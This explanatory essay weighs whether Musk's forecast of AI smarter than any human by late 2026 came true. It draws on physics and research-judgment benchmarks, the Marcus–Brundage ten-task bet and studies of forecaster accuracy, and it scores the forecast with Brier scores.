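GPT-6 Astra passed 23.2 percent of its attempts, although it had solved 98 percent of the problems in TheoPhysEval. Chandra and colleagues had already suggested why the two abilities might differ. A physicist reaches a concrete calculation only late in a project, after choosing a good question and making it solvable. In their experience, AI is poor at switching to a related but easier problem when the first proves too hard, and when asked for new problems, it focuses on details that people find uninteresting. They could not quantify these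 impressions.

You et al. had physicists read all 168 attempts from an earlier run of GPT-6 Astra and measured how often each kind of failure occurred. Lack of knowledge was seldom the cause. In 48 percent of the failures, the reasoning was not rigorous enough. For example, the system would check its answer with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. In 34 percent, it lacked the intuition to see what mattered, such as the main source of error in an experiment.

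The comparison with the physicists is not quite fair, because they had spent more than 8,000 hours on the original projects, or over 140 hours per project, while each AI attempt was limited to ten hours. You and colleagues also found that nine of the 168 attempts they reviewed had failed because of grading faults. Correcting these raised that run's pass rate from 14.9 to 20.2 percent, which is still low. They also did not test the unreleased Anthropic models behind the Riemann and invariant subspace results, and Musk's forecast does not require the AI to have been released.

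AI models were also weak at judging the work of others. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Sarah Wang described a rerun in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two newer models scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, and one scored below it.

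With only 92 pairs, chance alone can easily move a score by five points:

standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points

The best model's 60 percent was therefore less than two standard errors above chance, and the newer models may not be worse. The gap to the human estimate is more than three standard errors, so chance is a less likely explanation for it. In principle, a model with better judgment than the experts would also disagree with them, as GPT-6 Astra did with the physicists' faulty solutions, but it should still agree with them more often than chance if their choices have any merit.

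AI's limits in controlling robots are a weaker objection to Musk's forecast. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid through ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Most adults would presumably do better, but Musk seems to have left manual skill out of his forecast. The result matters more for Hassabis's definition of AGI, which includes robotics.

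People therefore remained ahead of AI in at least two intellectual fields, so AI had not met the strict reading of the forecast. To meet it by the earlier date, AI would have to close both gaps by 31 December, which is very unlikely. The forecast could still come true by the later date, because another year is long enough for large changes, as the mathematics scores show.

### Marcus's ten tasks

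Marcus had his own test for AI on a par with leading humans, a bet he made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, which is also the latest date in Musk's forecast. Several of the tasks come from the bet that Musk ignored in 2022, but Marcus and Brundage dropped the kitchen test because they wanted to leave out robotics.

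Brundage bet $20,000 against $2,000, with all the money going to charity. At those odds, the bet is worth taking only for someone who thinks the chance of success is above 91 percent (20,000 / 22,000). That is about as confident as Musk was when he said "no later than next year", and Brundage's prediction also came with a test.

In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The table compares each task with results from that autumn.

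| Task | Level | Results since September |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | Ordinary adult | None that settles it |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the text | Ordinary adult | None that settles it |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Ordinary adult | None that settles it |
| Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Ordinary adult | None that settles it |
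| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | None that settles it |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Expert | Partial: AI proved security properties of existing code |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no help | Best humans | None that settles it |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no help | Best humans | None that settles it |
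| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no help | Best humans | Disputable: major results in mathematics, none in physics |
| Convert written proofs into a form that a computer can check | Best humans | Probably achieved, though not on the agreed test |

AI had come closest on the last task. Litt had objected that the original version was too hard, so Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which AI must convert. The papers rely only on results already in formal libraries or close to them. OpenAI's models put their local smoothing proof into Lean the day after finding it, and the Riemann proof is far longer than any ordinary paper. These are AI's own proofs rather than a sample of other people's, but a system that can do this should be able to handle most of the 20.

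It is less clear whether AI could do the coding task. In October, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. A proof that a program cannot crash in a certain way is stronger evidence than any number of tests. However, people had already written those libraries, and a secure program can still do the wrong thing. The bet requires new code without bugs, written from a description by someone who may not be a programmer.

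The discovery task could cause the most argument. Proving a famous conjecture from a single prompt involves little human help, but the judges would have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery and whether it shifts a paradigm. In physics, Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that AI working on its own had not made a notable breakthrough. VentureBeat reported a month later that AI had helped produce a candidate framework for quantum gravity, which would be Nobel-calibre work if it proved correct.

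The count had thus risen from "approximately zero" to one task, or perhaps two or three, well short of eight. The true number may be higher, because a task can count even if nobody has attempted it. Marcus and Brundage told the judges to ask whether success is technically feasible at a modest cost, for instance $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Companies have little reason to spend that much on some of the tasks, such as writing an obituary.

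### Were the sceptics wrong about Musk?

Most forecasters had expected less of AI than it achieved. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

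Todd's forecasts were among the more optimistic, but he still underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He also gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for such a feat was about 2054. OpenAI's models solved one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

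One of Todd's mistakes was to think about benchmark scores in percentage points. When AI improves steadily, its score may double in each period for a while, going from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and then 32 percent. The first three doublings add 14 points in total, and the fourth alone adds 16. Someone who sees the score rise from 2 to 4 percent and expects another two points in the next period would therefore guess too low.

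Todd's findings are a reason to distrust the slowest forecasts, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050, but they are much weaker support for Musk's forecast. A trader who gave AGI before 2027 a 5 percent chance may have greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and still been right about the date. Most of the cautious forecasters, like Todd, also correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on growth or employment.

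Marcus has so far been right about Musk's forecast. He predicted that there would be no AGI in 2026 or 2027, and on the strict reading that looks set to hold for 2026. But he was wrong about AI's progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee how fast it would be, and Todd recalled that Marcus had dismissed Schmidt's forecast as "pure fantasy".

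The most aggressive forecasts were slightly too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised the figure to about 75 percent. At the lower pace, the scenario's jump from fully automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected it later, because growth in computing power and staff would slow.

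Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders expect in six months takes six to 18. The Davos forecast looked about 11 months ahead, to the end of 2026. Multiplying that by one to three gives a range from the end of 2026 to late 2028, and Musk allowed for 2028 in the September post that Mehta reported. The rule is rough and comes from a short period of unusually fast progress. If it holds, those who said Musk's forecast was too early were right, but many of them were further off than he was.

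### Scoring "might" and "will"

Forecasters often grade a probability with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Musk gave no probability, so someone has to choose numbers for his words. In the table, "might" counts as 50 percent and "will", the word AFP used in its report, counts as 95 percent. The table also includes Manifold's 5 percent from February for comparison, on the assumption that the market's question about AGI describes the same event.

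| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Probability | Score if it fails | Score if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Might", as Musk said | 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Will", as AFP reported | 95 percent | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| Manifold's traders, February | 5 percent | 0.0025 | 0.90 |

If "might" is read as a 50 percent forecast, its Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens, so Musk could not gain or lose much by saying it. Reporters who changed the word to "will", read as 95 percent, made him look far more wrong if the forecast fails and far more impressive if it succeeds. "Will" would have been the better choice only if Musk thought the chance was above 72.5 percent, halfway between the two probabilities.

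The score depends heavily on the probability assigned to "might", which many people use for things they think unlikely. At 20 percent, Musk would score 0.04 if the forecast fails and 0.64 if it succeeds.

One forecast is little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, so it helps to add an earlier one. In April 2024 Musk said that AI smarter than any one human would "probably" arrive around the end of 2025. It did not, and if "probably" is read as 70 percent, that forecast scores 0.49. The Davos forecast scores 0.25 however 2026 ends, so his average is 0.37. Someone who answered "50 percent" to both questions would have done better, with an average of 0.25.

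The scores depend even more on the choice of reading than on the choice of number. On the narrow reading, the forecast has already come true, so "will" scores 0.0025 and Manifold's traders score 0.90. On the strict reading, the scores will almost certainly be reversed. Musk set no resolution criteria, so nobody has the authority to choose between the readings.

Commentary published in November did not settle whether AI had become smarter than any human. Musk declared on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived. The same day, Marcus wrote that the Riemann proof did not mean AGI had arrived, because AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. Five days later, VentureBeat judged that people were "not yet in a post-human Singularity", since researchers still set the agenda and had to interpret the results, but added that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". Neither Marcus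 nor VentureBeat was assessing the Davos forecast.

The website AI Forecast Ledger listed 11 forecasts in early September on its page *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). It marked Musk's prediction for the end of 2025 as missed and did not include his Davos forecast.
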